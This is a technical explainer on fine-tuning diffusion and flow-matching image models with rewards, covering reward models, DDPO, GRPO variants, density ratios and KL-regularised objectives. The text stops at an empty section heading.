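# Reward and fine-tuning of diffusion models: implicit rewards, KL-regularised tuning and over-optimisation

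## What are diffusion models, reward models and reference models?

A diffusion model generates a sample, most often an image, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Most well-known text-to-image systems work this way, and researchers also build diffusion models for video, audio, molecules and robot control. A developer first trains the model to imitate a large collection of data. To fine-tune it with a reward, the developer then picks a score that rates finished samples, adjusts the model's weights so that its samples score higher, and usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Comparing the models before and after tuning gives another score, the implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable tuning has made each denoising step.

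### Adding noise and taking it away

The forward process destroys data on a fixed schedule. It starts from a clean image x_0 and, at each step t, shrinks the current image slightly and adds fresh Gaussian noise:

x_t = √(1 − η_t²) x_{t−1} + η_t ε_t, with ε_t ~ N(0, I)

The number η_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise goes in at step t. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so one can jump straight to any noise level:

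x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t ε

Here a_t is the product of all the shrinking factors up to step t, and b_t = √(1 − a_t²). As t grows, a_t falls towards zero, and by the last step T almost nothing of the image remains. The forward process has no learned parts.

Generating an image means running this process backwards. The backward step is hard to compute because the probability of x_{t−1} given x_t depends on how common each noisy image is overall, which depends on the unknown distribution of real images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by also conditioning on the clean image x_0. The backward step is then exactly Gaussian, with a mean that is a weighted average of x_0 and x_t. Training a network to match these Gaussian steps has the same optimum as training it to match the intractable one. The network is not given x_0 when it generates, so it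 learns an average over all the clean images that could have led to x_t.

The learned reverse process is then a chain of Gaussian denoising steps:

p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = N(μ_θ(x_t, t, c), σ_t² I)

The context c is the prompt, the mean μ_θ comes from the network, and the variance σ_t² comes from the schedule and is the same in every coordinate. In practice the network usually outputs a guess ε_θ at the noise in x_t, and a formula turns that guess into the mean:

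μ_θ(x_t, t, c) = (x_t − (η_t² / b_t) ε_θ(x_t, t, c)) / √(1 − η_t²)

A denoising step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little new noise of standard deviation σ_t. The model learns to predict noise by regression. Each training example is an image with known noise added at a chosen level, and the loss is the squared error of the model's prediction of that noise. Generation starts by drawing x_T from pure noise, then applies the denoising step for t = T, T−1, ..., 1. The sequence x_T, ..., x_0 is called a trajectory. Early steps settle the layout of the picture and later ones fill in detail. The original recipe needs around 1,000 steps because a single Gaussian describes the true backward step well only when each step removes little noise.

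The probability density of each denoising step can be evaluated directly, but the density of the finished image cannot, because it is an integral over every trajectory that could have produced that image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) bases its tuning method on this difference, treating each denoising step as one decision in a series.

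### Scores, velocities and samplers

The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, ∇_x log p_t(x_t) at noise level t. It is a vector pointing in the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest. Noise prediction is the same thing in other units: for an ideal network, the score equals −ε_θ / b_t. (The word has nothing to do with a reward "score", an unlucky collision that the literature has never fixed.)

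Many newer image models use flow matching, in which the network outputs a velocity: the rate at which a sample at x_t should move as t changes. In the commonest version t runs continuously from 0 to 1, with a_t = 1 − t and b_t = t. The path from image to noise is then a straight line, and the ideal velocity v is the average of ε − x_0 over all the pairs that could have produced x_t. A line of algebra recovers the score:

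∇_x log p_t(x_t) = −(x_t + (1 − t) v(x_t, t)) / t

A flow-matching model therefore carries the same information as a noise-predicting one. Lai and colleagues prove this for any schedule of a_t and b_t, and show that the training losses differ only in how heavily they weight each noise level.

A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, as in the Gaussian step above, so one starting point x_T can lead to many different images. The amount of added noise can be changed after training. Every setting produces the same distribution of images at each noise level if the score is exact and the steps are vanishingly small, but the distributions differ with a real network and a few dozen steps.

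A deterministic sampler adds no noise and follows an ordinary differential equation from x_T to x_0, so the only randomness is in the starting point. DDIM, a widely used fast sampler, works this way, and flow-matching models normally do too. A deterministic step has only one possible outcome and therefore no probability density. Computing the probability of a step from a flow-matching model therefore requires first converting velocity to score and adding some noise back in.

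Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt at sampling time without touching the weights. During training, the developer replaces the prompt with an empty one in a fraction of cases, typically a tenth, so that a single network learns both the prompted and the unprompted score. The sampler then uses

unprompted score + w × (prompted score − unprompted score)

With w = 1, this is the ordinary prompted model. Larger values make samples match the prompt more closely but usually reduce their variety. Lai and colleagues show that guided sampling of this type does not, in general, draw from the reweighted distribution that motivates the formula.

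### Why imitation is not enough

The training loss of a diffusion model comes from a bound on the likelihood of the data, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce its training set's mixture of good and bad pictures, which is not what users want. In *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues point out that the training data are noisy and that real prompts do not resemble the captions in them. As a result, they write, models produce the wrong number of objects or the wrong attributes, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content. Liu, Shao and colleagues' survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a similar problem in drug design, where a pre-trained model proposes plausible molecules that bind poorly to their target.

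Black and colleagues note that training objectives closer to true likelihood often make images look worse. Prompting is also limited, because a prompt can only control properties that the training captions describe, and hardly any captions mention properties such as file size.

### What the different rewards measure

A reward is a function r(x_0, c) that takes a finished sample x_0 and its prompt c and returns a number. Some rewards are a few lines of code, and others are large neural networks. A learned reward is called a reward model.

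File size is the simplest reward. Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels and rewarded either small or large files after JPEG compression. The measurement is exact and requires no judgement about what the picture shows. Tuning for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, while tuning for large files added high-frequency noise and sharp edges. The pictures aren't useful in themselves, but the task is a clean test of a tuning method because the reward and the goal are the same.

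An aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive people would find an image. The LAION predictor, which the same experiments used, is a linear function fitted to 176,000 human ratings. Its input is the image's embedding from CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions into a shared space. The predictor does not receive the prompt, so it does not penalise an attractive image for showing the wrong subject. Its scores also reflect the tastes of its raters, who gave their highest ratings mostly to artwork, and a model tuned on it shifted from naturalistic images to artistic drawings.

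Preference models try to capture overall human judgement, prompt included. Their training data are comparisons: a person sees two images for one prompt and picks the better. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties that choice to a difference in reward:

P(x beats x′ | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, c) − r(x′, c))))

Training maximises the probability of the observed choices. The formula uses only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's rewards does not change its result.

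ImageReward is an early example. Xu and colleagues collected 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 real user prompts and trained a scorer on top of BLIP, another image-and-text network. On held-out prompts, it agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor, 54.8% for the similarity of image and prompt in CLIP's space, and 50% for guessing. Two of the annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, so much of the scorer's error reflects disagreement among people. Averaging reduces this error, and mean ImageReward scores put six image generators in the same order as the researchers' own rankings. But six generators is a small sample, and tuning uses the scores of individual images, which are still noisy.

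PickScore and the first two versions of HPS (Human Preference Score) fine-tune CLIP on larger sets of choices, while HPSv3 starts from a general vision-language model. All of these models learned from the output of particular generators, so they become outdated as generators change. *HPSv3++* (2026) documents cases in which HPSv3 scores poor or off-topic images highly and underrates good ones from newer generators. It also reports that the spread of HPSv3's scores narrowed from 1.07 to 0.82 over a tuning run, and interprets this as a sign that the reward model was losing its ability to tell the images apart. The spread of the replacement model's scores widened instead, but its training explicitly encouraged a wide spread, so the comparison is weaker evidence of an improvement than it appears.

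A single preference score also combines qualities that users care about separately. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines PickScore with its own preference model, trained on around 5 million votes, but finds that such rewards do not explicitly check whether the image follows the prompt. To address this, it uses two narrower scores, one that rewards requested content when it is present and another that penalises unwanted additions.

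Object checks use a detector to find the things the prompt names and verify their number, colour or position. A text-recognition reward is narrower. It uses software to read the lettering in the image and compare it with the words the prompt asked for. Both give a clearer right-or-wrong result than a preference model, but they measure nothing else, so an ugly image with two correctly placed cats, or a ruined street scene with a legible sign, can get full marks.

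The most flexible option is to use a large vision-language model as the judge. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) notes that such a judge needs no extra training and can be used in many pipelines. Black and colleagues used a model called LLaVA to describe each image, then rewarded similarity between the description and the prompt. The tuned model followed odd prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" much better, but its images also became cartoon-like, which the prompts hadn't asked for. Black and colleagues suspect either that animals doing human activities are mostly cartoons in the training data, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, the drift comes from a flaw in the reward and is a mild case of reward hacking, in which tuning exploits a gap between the score and the goal.

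### Measuring distance from the original model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p is from another, q:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = E_{x ~ p}[log p(x) − log q(x)]

The KL divergence D_KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose p is q with half of its probability removed and the rest doubled to compensate. Then D_KL(p ‖ q) is log 2, about 0.69, while D_KL(q ‖ p) is infinite, because q still produces samples that p cannot.

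For two Gaussians with means μ_1 and μ_2 and the same variance σ² in every coordinate, the normalising constants cancel and the expectation reduces to

D_KL = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² / (2σ²)

The divergence is symmetric in this case, which arises when two diffusion models with the same schedule take a denoising step from the same x_t. Small shifts in the mean add up across coordinates. Stable Diffusion v1.4, which Black and colleagues used in their experiments, denoises a compressed array of 16,384 numbers, so moving every coordinate of the mean by a hundredth of σ_t gives a divergence of about 0.8 for that step.

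A reference model, p_ref, is the frozen pre-trained diffusion model against which the tuned model p_θ is compared. Tuning starts from p_ref because it already makes realistic samples, and most rewards measure realism badly or not at all. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) justifies adding a KL penalty by the risk that the tuned model moves too far from p_ref.

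## How can denoising be treated as a sequence of decisions?

A reward scores a finished image, but a diffusion model's probabilities can be computed only for the individual steps that produce it. In 2023 two groups independently addressed this by describing denoising as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. In an MDP, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Black and colleagues called their method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same formulation and added a KL penalty.

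### The denoising MDP

The parts of the MDP are:

- **State:** the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, (c, t, x_t).
- **Action:** the next, slightly cleaner image, x_{t−1}.
- **Policy** (the rule for choosing actions): the model's own denoising step, p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c).
- **Transition:** deterministic. The new state is (c, t−1, x_{t−1}).
- **Reward:** r(x_0, c) at the last step, and zero at every step before it.

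An episode starts with a prompt from the training set and a sample of pure noise x_T, and it ends after T actions. The rewards along a trajectory add up to r(x_0, c), so maximising total reward in this MDP is the same as maximising the average reward of finished images. Fan and colleagues use the same MDP but count the steps upwards from the noise.

This is an unusual MDP. In a board game or a robotics task, the environment responds to each action in a way that the agent can't fully control. Here the environment contributes nothing: the action simply becomes the next state, and all the randomness after x_T comes from the policy. The probability of a whole trajectory is therefore a product of known factors:

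p_θ(x_T, ..., x_0 | c) = p(x_T) × ∏_t p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

Each factor is a Gaussian density with a simple logarithm:

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

The constant depends on the noise schedule and the size of the image, but not on the weights. To evaluate this expression, we run the network once on x_t and measure how far the sampled x_{t−1} is from the predicted mean. Both the result and its gradient with respect to the weights are exact.

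### Treating the whole image as one decision

An older approach, reward-weighted regression, ignores the steps. It corresponds to an MDP with a single decision:

| | One-step MDP | Multi-step MDP |
|---|---|---|
| State | prompt c | (c, t, x_t) |
| Action | finished image x_0 | next image x_{t−1} |
| Policy | p_θ(x_0 \| c) | p_θ(x_{t−1} \| x_t, c) |
| Density of an action | an integral over all trajectories | a Gaussian formula |
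| Length of an episode | 1 action | T actions |

Reward-weighted regression generates images with the current model, scores them, and then trains on them with the ordinary noise-prediction loss, giving each image the weight

w(x_0, c) = exp(r(x_0, c) / β) / Z

Z normalises the weights, and the temperature β > 0 sets how strongly they favour high rewards. A simpler variant keeps only the images above a reward threshold and weights them equally. Both versions need very little change to existing training code.

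These weights are justified for models whose likelihood can be computed, because maximising the weighted log-likelihood approximately maximises the reward, subject to a limit on the KL divergence. But the noise-prediction loss comes from a bound on the log-likelihood, and the justification does not hold for a weighted bound. Black and colleagues conclude that the method has no proper theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimises the reward only very approximately.

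Fan and colleagues object instead that when the training images all come from the original model, the tuned model can only imitate the best of what the original produced. A method that draws new images after every update can move towards images that the original almost never made. This objection is weaker when reward-weighted regression alternates between sampling and training, as it did in Black and colleagues' experiments.

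### Deriving the policy gradient

The objective is the expected reward, J(θ) = E[r(x_0, c)], averaged over prompts and trajectories. The weights θ affect J only by changing which trajectories are likely, so the derivative has to act on the trajectory distribution. Applying the identity ∇p = p ∇log p gives

∇J(θ) = E[r(x_0, c) ∇log p_θ(x_T, ..., x_0 | c)]

The logarithm turns the product over steps into a sum, and the term for x_T drops out because the starting noise does not depend on θ:

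∇J(θ) = E[r(x_0, c) Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

Fan and colleagues prove that this formula holds when the trajectory density times the reward, and the gradient of that product, are continuous in θ. Reinforcement learning researchers call this estimator REINFORCE. It requires the reward's value but not its gradient, so the reward could be file size, a score from a text-recognition program or a human rating.

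The Gaussian form shows what an update does. For one step,

∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = (∂μ_θ/∂θ)ᵀ (x_{t−1} − μ_θ) / σ_t²

The difference x_{t−1} − μ_θ is the noise that the sampler added at that step. The update shifts the predicted mean towards that noise if the finished image scored well, and away from it if the image scored badly (once the rewards have been centred, as below). Over many samples, the noise directions that don't affect the reward cancel out.

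Multiplying by the raw reward works poorly in practice. If all rewards are positive, the update raises the probability of every sampled step, and learning depends on small differences between large increases. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt fixes this without changing the expected gradient, because ∇log p_θ averages to zero under the model's own samples. Black and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, A. Normalising per prompt also stops easy prompts, whose images all score well, from dominating the update.

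#### Reusing samples

The formula above holds only for trajectories sampled with the current weights, so each update would need a new batch of images. Importance sampling lets a batch serve for several updates. Let θ_old be the weights that generated the batch, and define the ratio

ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_θ_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

The estimator multiplies each step's term by ρ_t and averages over the old trajectories. This accounts for the changed probability of taking the step from x_t, but not for the changed probability of reaching x_t, which would require the ratios of all the earlier steps. The estimate is therefore reliable only while the new and old models are close.

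DDPO keeps them close by clipping, a device from the widely used algorithm proximal policy optimisation. For each step, it maximises

min(ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function restricts ρ_t to the given range. When A is positive, the gradient vanishes once the step has become more than 1 + ε times as probable as it was. When A is negative, it vanishes once the ratio drops below 1 − ε. One batch can then move the model only a limited distance.

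### What DDPO achieved

Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 50 denoising steps. In each iteration, they generated 256 images and made one update on each of four batches of 64. The clip range ε was 1e-4, which they describe as very small compared with standard reinforcement learning tasks. They updated only the denoising network and kept the text encoder and image decoder frozen.

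When the researchers used classifier-free guidance but trained only the prompted prediction, performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round. They suspect that each update left the guidance weight miscalibrated, which degraded the next round's images. They therefore fixed the weight at 5 and used the guided prediction in both training and sampling, so that they trained the same policy that generated the images.

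DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on all three tasks tested, which were small file size, large file size and aesthetic score. The comparison counted how many reward evaluations each method used. Importance sampling did slightly better than DDPO's plain estimator, probably because it made more updates per batch. The two weighting schemes for reward-weighted regression performed about equally.

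The comparison is confounded because reward-weighted regression collected 10,000 images per iteration and so trained on much staler data. Black and colleagues tested this by varying how often the method collected new images. More frequent collection helped up to a point and then hurt, and the method did not match DDPO's final reward at any setting. A later experiment by another group, described below, also found little benefit from reward weighting.

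They also compared DDPO with universal guidance, which steers each sampling step along the gradient of the aesthetic predictor without changing the model's weights. For the prompt "wolf", the original model's average aesthetic score was 5.95, universal guidance raised it to 6.14, and DDPO reached 6.63 after 20,000 reward evaluations. Guidance took almost two minutes per image on one graphics processor, compared with four seconds for the tuned model. The averages cover only 50 images of a single prompt. Both methods were optimising this score, so the averages measure how well they did that, not whether people would prefer the images.

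The gains carried over to other prompts. A model tuned for aesthetic score on 45 common animals improved almost as much on animals it had not trained on, and somewhat less on everyday objects such as toasters. In the prompt-following task, the model improved on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", only because it was also learning from related ones. The original model never succeeded at that prompt, so training on it alone would have had no successful image to reinforce.

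### Extending the method to flow models

DDPO needs random denoising steps, but flow-matching models usually use deterministic samplers. Without random steps, the ratio ρ_t is undefined and the model can explore alternatives only by changing the starting noise. In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solved this in much the same way.

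Both put randomness back into the sampler in a way that, ideally, leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. With t running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), a deterministic step of length Δ moves the sample from x_t to x_t − Δ v, where v is the predicted velocity. The stochastic version is

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ v + (Δ g_t² / 2) ∇log p_t(x_t) + g_t √Δ ε

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise and g_t controls its strength. The added noise spreads the samples out, while the score term pulls them back towards more probable images. The velocity determines the score, so the conversion needs no retraining. Each step is now Gaussian with standard deviation g_t √Δ, so the DDPO formulas apply again.

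Liu and colleagues set g_t = a √(t / (1 − t)) and tried several values of a. At 0.1, the model explored too little and learned slowly. A value of 0.7 worked well, and raising it further, up to 1.0, did not help. With much more noise, image quality collapsed, every reward was zero and training failed.

#### Scoring each image against its group

Both methods take their advantage from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from language-model training. For each prompt the model generates a group of G images with rewards r_1, ..., r_G, and image i receives

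A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

An image therefore counts as good or bad only relative to others for the same prompt. DDPO's implementation also normalised rewards prompt by prompt, although Xue and colleagues present prompt-level advantages as a departure from DDPO. DDPO's running averages include rewards for images from earlier versions of the model, whereas GRPO uses only the current group.

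Dividing by the group's standard deviation is a problem when the images in a group score almost the same, because it turns tiny differences into large advantages. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which adapts these methods to models that generate in a few steps, subtracts the prompt's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If all the images in a group score exactly the same, neither version learns anything from that prompt. Graded rewards make such ties less common. For example, in Flow-GRPO's counting task, an image with three of four requested giraffes gets a reward of 0.75, and the text-rendering reward falls gradually with the number of wrong letters.

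#### Results

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 images. They trained on 10-step trajectories but tested with the usual 40 steps. The short trajectories produced visibly worse images, with colour drift and blurred detail, but the model could still learn from the differences between images in a group. Training ran more than four times as fast as with 40 steps and reached the same final reward. Cutting to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain.

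DanceGRPO works with diffusion and flow models, for both images and video. Its experiments used 12 samples per prompt, more than 10,000 prompts, and a random 60% of the steps in each trajectory.

| Source | Model | Score used as the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval (object checks) | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 |
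| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |
| Xue and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | HPS-v2.1 | 0.239 | 0.365 |
| Xue and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | HPS-v2.1 | 0.304 | 0.372 |
| Xue and colleagues | HunyuanVideo | VideoAlign motion quality | 1.37 | 3.85 |

Each row uses the same kind of score for training and testing, so tests further from the training task are more informative. Flow-GRPO's gains on GenEval largely held up in such tests. Accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 kinds of object absent from training. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model produced five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a separate benchmark with different kinds of prompt, the score for placing objects in two dimensions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, though the score for textures fell slightly.

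Tuning FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching image model, on the HPS-v2.1 reward alone lowered its score on GenEval, which was not part of the training reward, from 0.659 to 0.561. When Xue and colleagues added a second reward for similarity between image and prompt, the GenEval score rose to 0.687, but HPS-v2.1 improved less.

Both groups also compared their methods with older ones. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, Xue and colleagues obtained an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.365 with DanceGRPO and 0.297 with DDPO. When they applied DDPO's objective to flow models, training always diverged. DanceGRPO changes several things at once, so these results don't show which change was responsible. Liu and colleagues' comparison is tighter because they kept the group size fixed and changed only the update rule. Flow-GRPO clearly outperformed reward-weighted regression, training on the best image of each group, and a method based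 on pairs of images. Reward-weighted regression did not improve during training, which matches Black and colleagues' findings.

### One reward for every step

All of these methods score only the finished image and apply that score to every step. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that GRPO's advantage has the same value at every step of a trajectory. Suppose the early steps produce an excellent layout and a late step ruins a face. If the image scores below its group's average, the update makes all of its steps less likely, including those that produced the layout. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions earned a reward. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes the problem as severe for visual generation.

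Using one reward for all steps does not bias the gradient. Across enough trajectories, good layouts appear with both good and ruined faces, and the errors average out. However, it does make the gradient noisier. As a rough illustration, suppose the reward were a sum of T independent contributions of equal variance, one from each step. Each step would then account for only 1/T of the variance in the reward, which is 2% with 50 steps and 10% with ten. The rest would be noise when estimating that step's effect, and only more samples could reduce it. Flow-GRPO's short training trajectories may therefore help with credit assignment as well as saving time, although Liu and colleagues attribute the faster training to sampling that takes less compute.

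Weighting every denoising step equally does not account for how much more some steps contribute to the improvement from training. Xue and colleagues trained an image version of HunyuanVideo on different subsets of its steps and found that the first 30%, starting from pure noise, contributed disproportionately. Training on those steps alone still gave worse results than training on the full trajectory, probably because the model also needs to learn the later refinements.

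The starting noise causes a related problem. It affects the quality of the finished image, but it is not an action, so the model cannot learn to change it. If the images in a group start from different noise, some get higher advantages because of their starting noise, and the update wrongly attributes this to their denoising steps. This may be why Xue and colleagues' video training became unstable and led to reward hacking when samples started from different noise. They avoid the problem by giving all samples for a prompt the same starting noise, x_T.

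Some researchers address credit assignment directly by designing rewards for intermediate steps. Advantage Weighted Matching, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues adapt, instead returns to treating the whole image as one decision. It adds fresh noise to a finished image and multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss by that image's advantage. The weights resemble those of reward-weighted regression but can be negative, so the model also learns to avoid bad images. The method works with any sampler and does not need to divide credit among steps, but it again relies on a bound instead of the exact likelihood.

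### How code computes the density ratio

The ratio ρ_t in these formulas compares the probabilities of an entire denoising step, but code may compute something different. For a Gaussian step, the log ratio is a sum over the N numbers in the compressed image:

log ρ_t = (‖x_{t−1} − μ_old‖² − ‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖²) / (2σ_t²)

Lin and colleagues' implementation averages the squared differences over those N numbers instead of adding them up. That divides the log ratio by N, so the quantity that enters the clipped objective is the density ratio raised to the power 1/N:

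ρ̄_t = ρ_t^(1/N)

The difference is very large. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the base model for Flow-GRPO and FewStepRL's image experiments, represents a 512 × 512 image as a 64 × 64 × 16 array, so N is 65,536. With a clip range of 1e-4 on the averaged version, the true density ratio of a step could reach about 700 before clipping took effect.

Averaging would also explain why DDPO needed such a small clip range. In the earlier example of Stable Diffusion v1.4 (N = 16,384), every coordinate of the mean moves by a hundredth of σ_t. The full log ratio then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 across samples, so the ratio itself often changes by a factor of two or more. A clip range of 1e-4 on the full ratio would take effect after shifts of around a millionth of σ_t per coordinate, which would prevent almost all learning. For the original shift, the averaged log ratio has a standard deviation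 of about 8e-5, close to the clip range of 1e-4 that Black and colleagues chose and that DanceGRPO also uses. These settings suggest that both implementations average too, even though the published formulas contain the full ratio.

Averaging is nearly harmless for the first update on a new batch. The old and new models are still identical, so both versions of the ratio equal 1, and the averaged gradient points in the same direction but is N times smaller. Common optimisers rescale gradients by their typical size, which removes most of that factor. In later updates, the averaged ratio stays very close to 1 even when the models differ substantially, so it no longer corrects for the samples having come from an older model. This is one reason Lin and colleagues call their ratio a surrogate and not an importance weight. Another is that the Gaussian used to score a step is not quite the distribution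 that produced it.

The choice also affects how strongly a KL penalty acts. If the code averages the log ratio but sums the penalty over all N numbers, the penalty is N times stronger relative to the reward than its nominal weight implies. Lin and colleagues average both. The same reported penalty weight may therefore keep a model much closer to the original in one paper than in another.

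## What does the KL penalty ask of the tuned model, and how is it computed?

The KL penalty that Fan and colleagues added is meant to keep the model from overfitting to a learned reward and losing some of its original skill. For one prompt c, the KL-regularised objective is

J(θ) = E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[r(x_0, c)] − β D_KL(p_θ(x_0 | c) ‖ p_ref(x_0 | c))

and training maximises its average over prompts. The weight β > 0 is the price, in units of reward, of one unit of KL divergence. Only its size relative to the reward matters, since doubling both leaves the best model unchanged. Fan and colleagues give the reward a weight of 10 and the KL a weight of 0.01, which is β = 0.001 in this notation.

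### The tilted distribution

Suppose the model could produce any distribution of finished samples. The best one is the tilted distribution:

p*(x_0 | c) = p_ref(x_0 | c) exp(r(x_0, c) / β) / Z(c)

Here Z(c) is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which must be finite, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why p* is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward:

r = β log p* − β log p_ref + β log Z(c)

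Substituting this into the objective cancels p_ref and leaves

J(θ) = β log Z(c) − β D_KL(p_θ ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on the tuned model, and the second is zero only when p_θ equals p*. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the same derivation for β = 1.

If one image's reward exceeds another's by β, tilting multiplies the ratio of the first image's probability to the second's by e ≈ 2.7. A very large β keeps the tilted distribution close to the reference, while a very small one concentrates it on the highest-reward images that the reference can produce. An image with zero probability under p_ref keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change the distribution, because Z(c) cancels it, so a preference model that determines only differences in reward is enough.

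#### A Gaussian example

Let the reference be a standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), and let r(x) = x. The tilted density is proportional to

exp(−x²/2 + x/β) = exp(−(x − 1/β)²/2) × constant

so the optimum is N(1/β, 1). Its expected reward is 1/β, and its KL divergence from the reference is 1/(2β²).

| β | Optimum | Expected reward | KL | Reference samples that score at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
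| 10 | N(0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 46% |
| 2 | N(0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 31% |
| 1 | N(1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.5 | N(2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | N(5, 1) | 5 | 12.5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.1 | N(10, 1) | 10 | 50 | about 1 in 10²³ |

Halving β doubles the reward and quadruples the KL. At β = 0.1, the reference model would practically never produce a typical sample from the tuned model, even with the penalty applied and perfect optimisation.

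The spread stays the same here only because the reward is linear. With a reward that peaks at 3, r(x) = −(x − 3)²/2, the optimum has variance β/(1 + β), which is about 0.09 for β = 0.1. The tuned model can therefore lose some variety even when the objective is optimised perfectly.

In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tune flow-matching models for robot control, but they also prove two facts about tilting that apply more generally. First, lowering β never brings the optimum closer to the reference. Second, if a reward is wrong by at most ε everywhere, the KL divergence between the tilted distributions for the right and wrong rewards is at most 2ε/β. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 1 for β = 0.1 and 100 for β = 0.001, so errors in the reward can distort the result much more when β is small.

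### From finished samples to trajectories

The KL in the objective compares distributions of finished samples, so it is a marginal KL. Computing it requires the densities of finished samples, which a diffusion model cannot evaluate because a finished sample is only the last item in the sequence the model generates. This problem doesn't arise for language models because their output is the whole sequence of choices, whose probability is a product of known factors.

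Fan and colleagues penalise the path KL instead, which compares distributions over whole trajectories. It is never smaller than the marginal KL. To prove this, split the probability of a trajectory into the probability of its endpoint and the probability of everything before it, given that endpoint. Taking the log ratio of the two models and averaging over the tuned model's trajectories gives

path KL = marginal KL + E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[D_KL(p_θ(x_{1:T} | x_0) ‖ p_ref(x_{1:T} | x_0))]

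where x_{1:T} stands for all the noisy images and the prompt is left out for brevity. The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) offers an intuition for the inequality: forgetting the path can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.

The path KL is easy to compute because the trajectory also splits in the order of sampling. Both models start from the same pure noise, so x_T contributes nothing, and the log ratio is a sum over denoising steps. Write D_t for the KL of one step, which has the simple Gaussian form given earlier:

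D_t(x_t) = ‖μ_θ(x_t, t, c) − μ_ref(x_t, t, c)‖² / (2σ_t²)

path KL = Σ_t E_{x_t ~ p_θ}[D_t(x_t)]

Computing the KL penalty means running the frozen reference network on each x_t in the tuned model's sampling trajectory and measuring how far apart the two networks' predicted means are.

#### How loose the bound can be

In a two-step chain, suppose the reference model adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 at each step. The tuned model adds the same noise but also shifts the first step by +1 and the second by −1. The shifts cancel, so the distribution of x_0 is unchanged and the marginal KL is 0. Each step still has D_t = 1²/2, so the path KL is 1. With shifts of +10 and −10, the path KL would be 100 and the marginal KL would still be 0.

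The difference comes entirely from the intermediate sample, x_1. Given the start and end of the chain, x_1 has variance 1/2 in both models, but its mean is 1 higher in the tuned model. The KL between these two Gaussians is 1²/(2 × 1/2) = 1.

This looseness need not change the optimum. Among tuned models with the same distribution of finished samples, the path KL is smallest when the noisy images, given x_0, have the same distribution as in the reference model, and the gap is then zero. Uehara and colleagues show that maximising the reward minus β times the path KL therefore gives the same tilted distribution, provided that tuning can also change the distribution of the starting noise.

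DPOK keeps the distribution of the starting noise x_T fixed, so tuning can't make promising starting points more likely. If x_T partly determines the finished image, the optimum is therefore no longer exactly p*. Dong and colleagues avoid this with a "memoryless" sampler, which adds enough noise during sampling to make the finished image independent of x_T.

#### Penalties on the velocity

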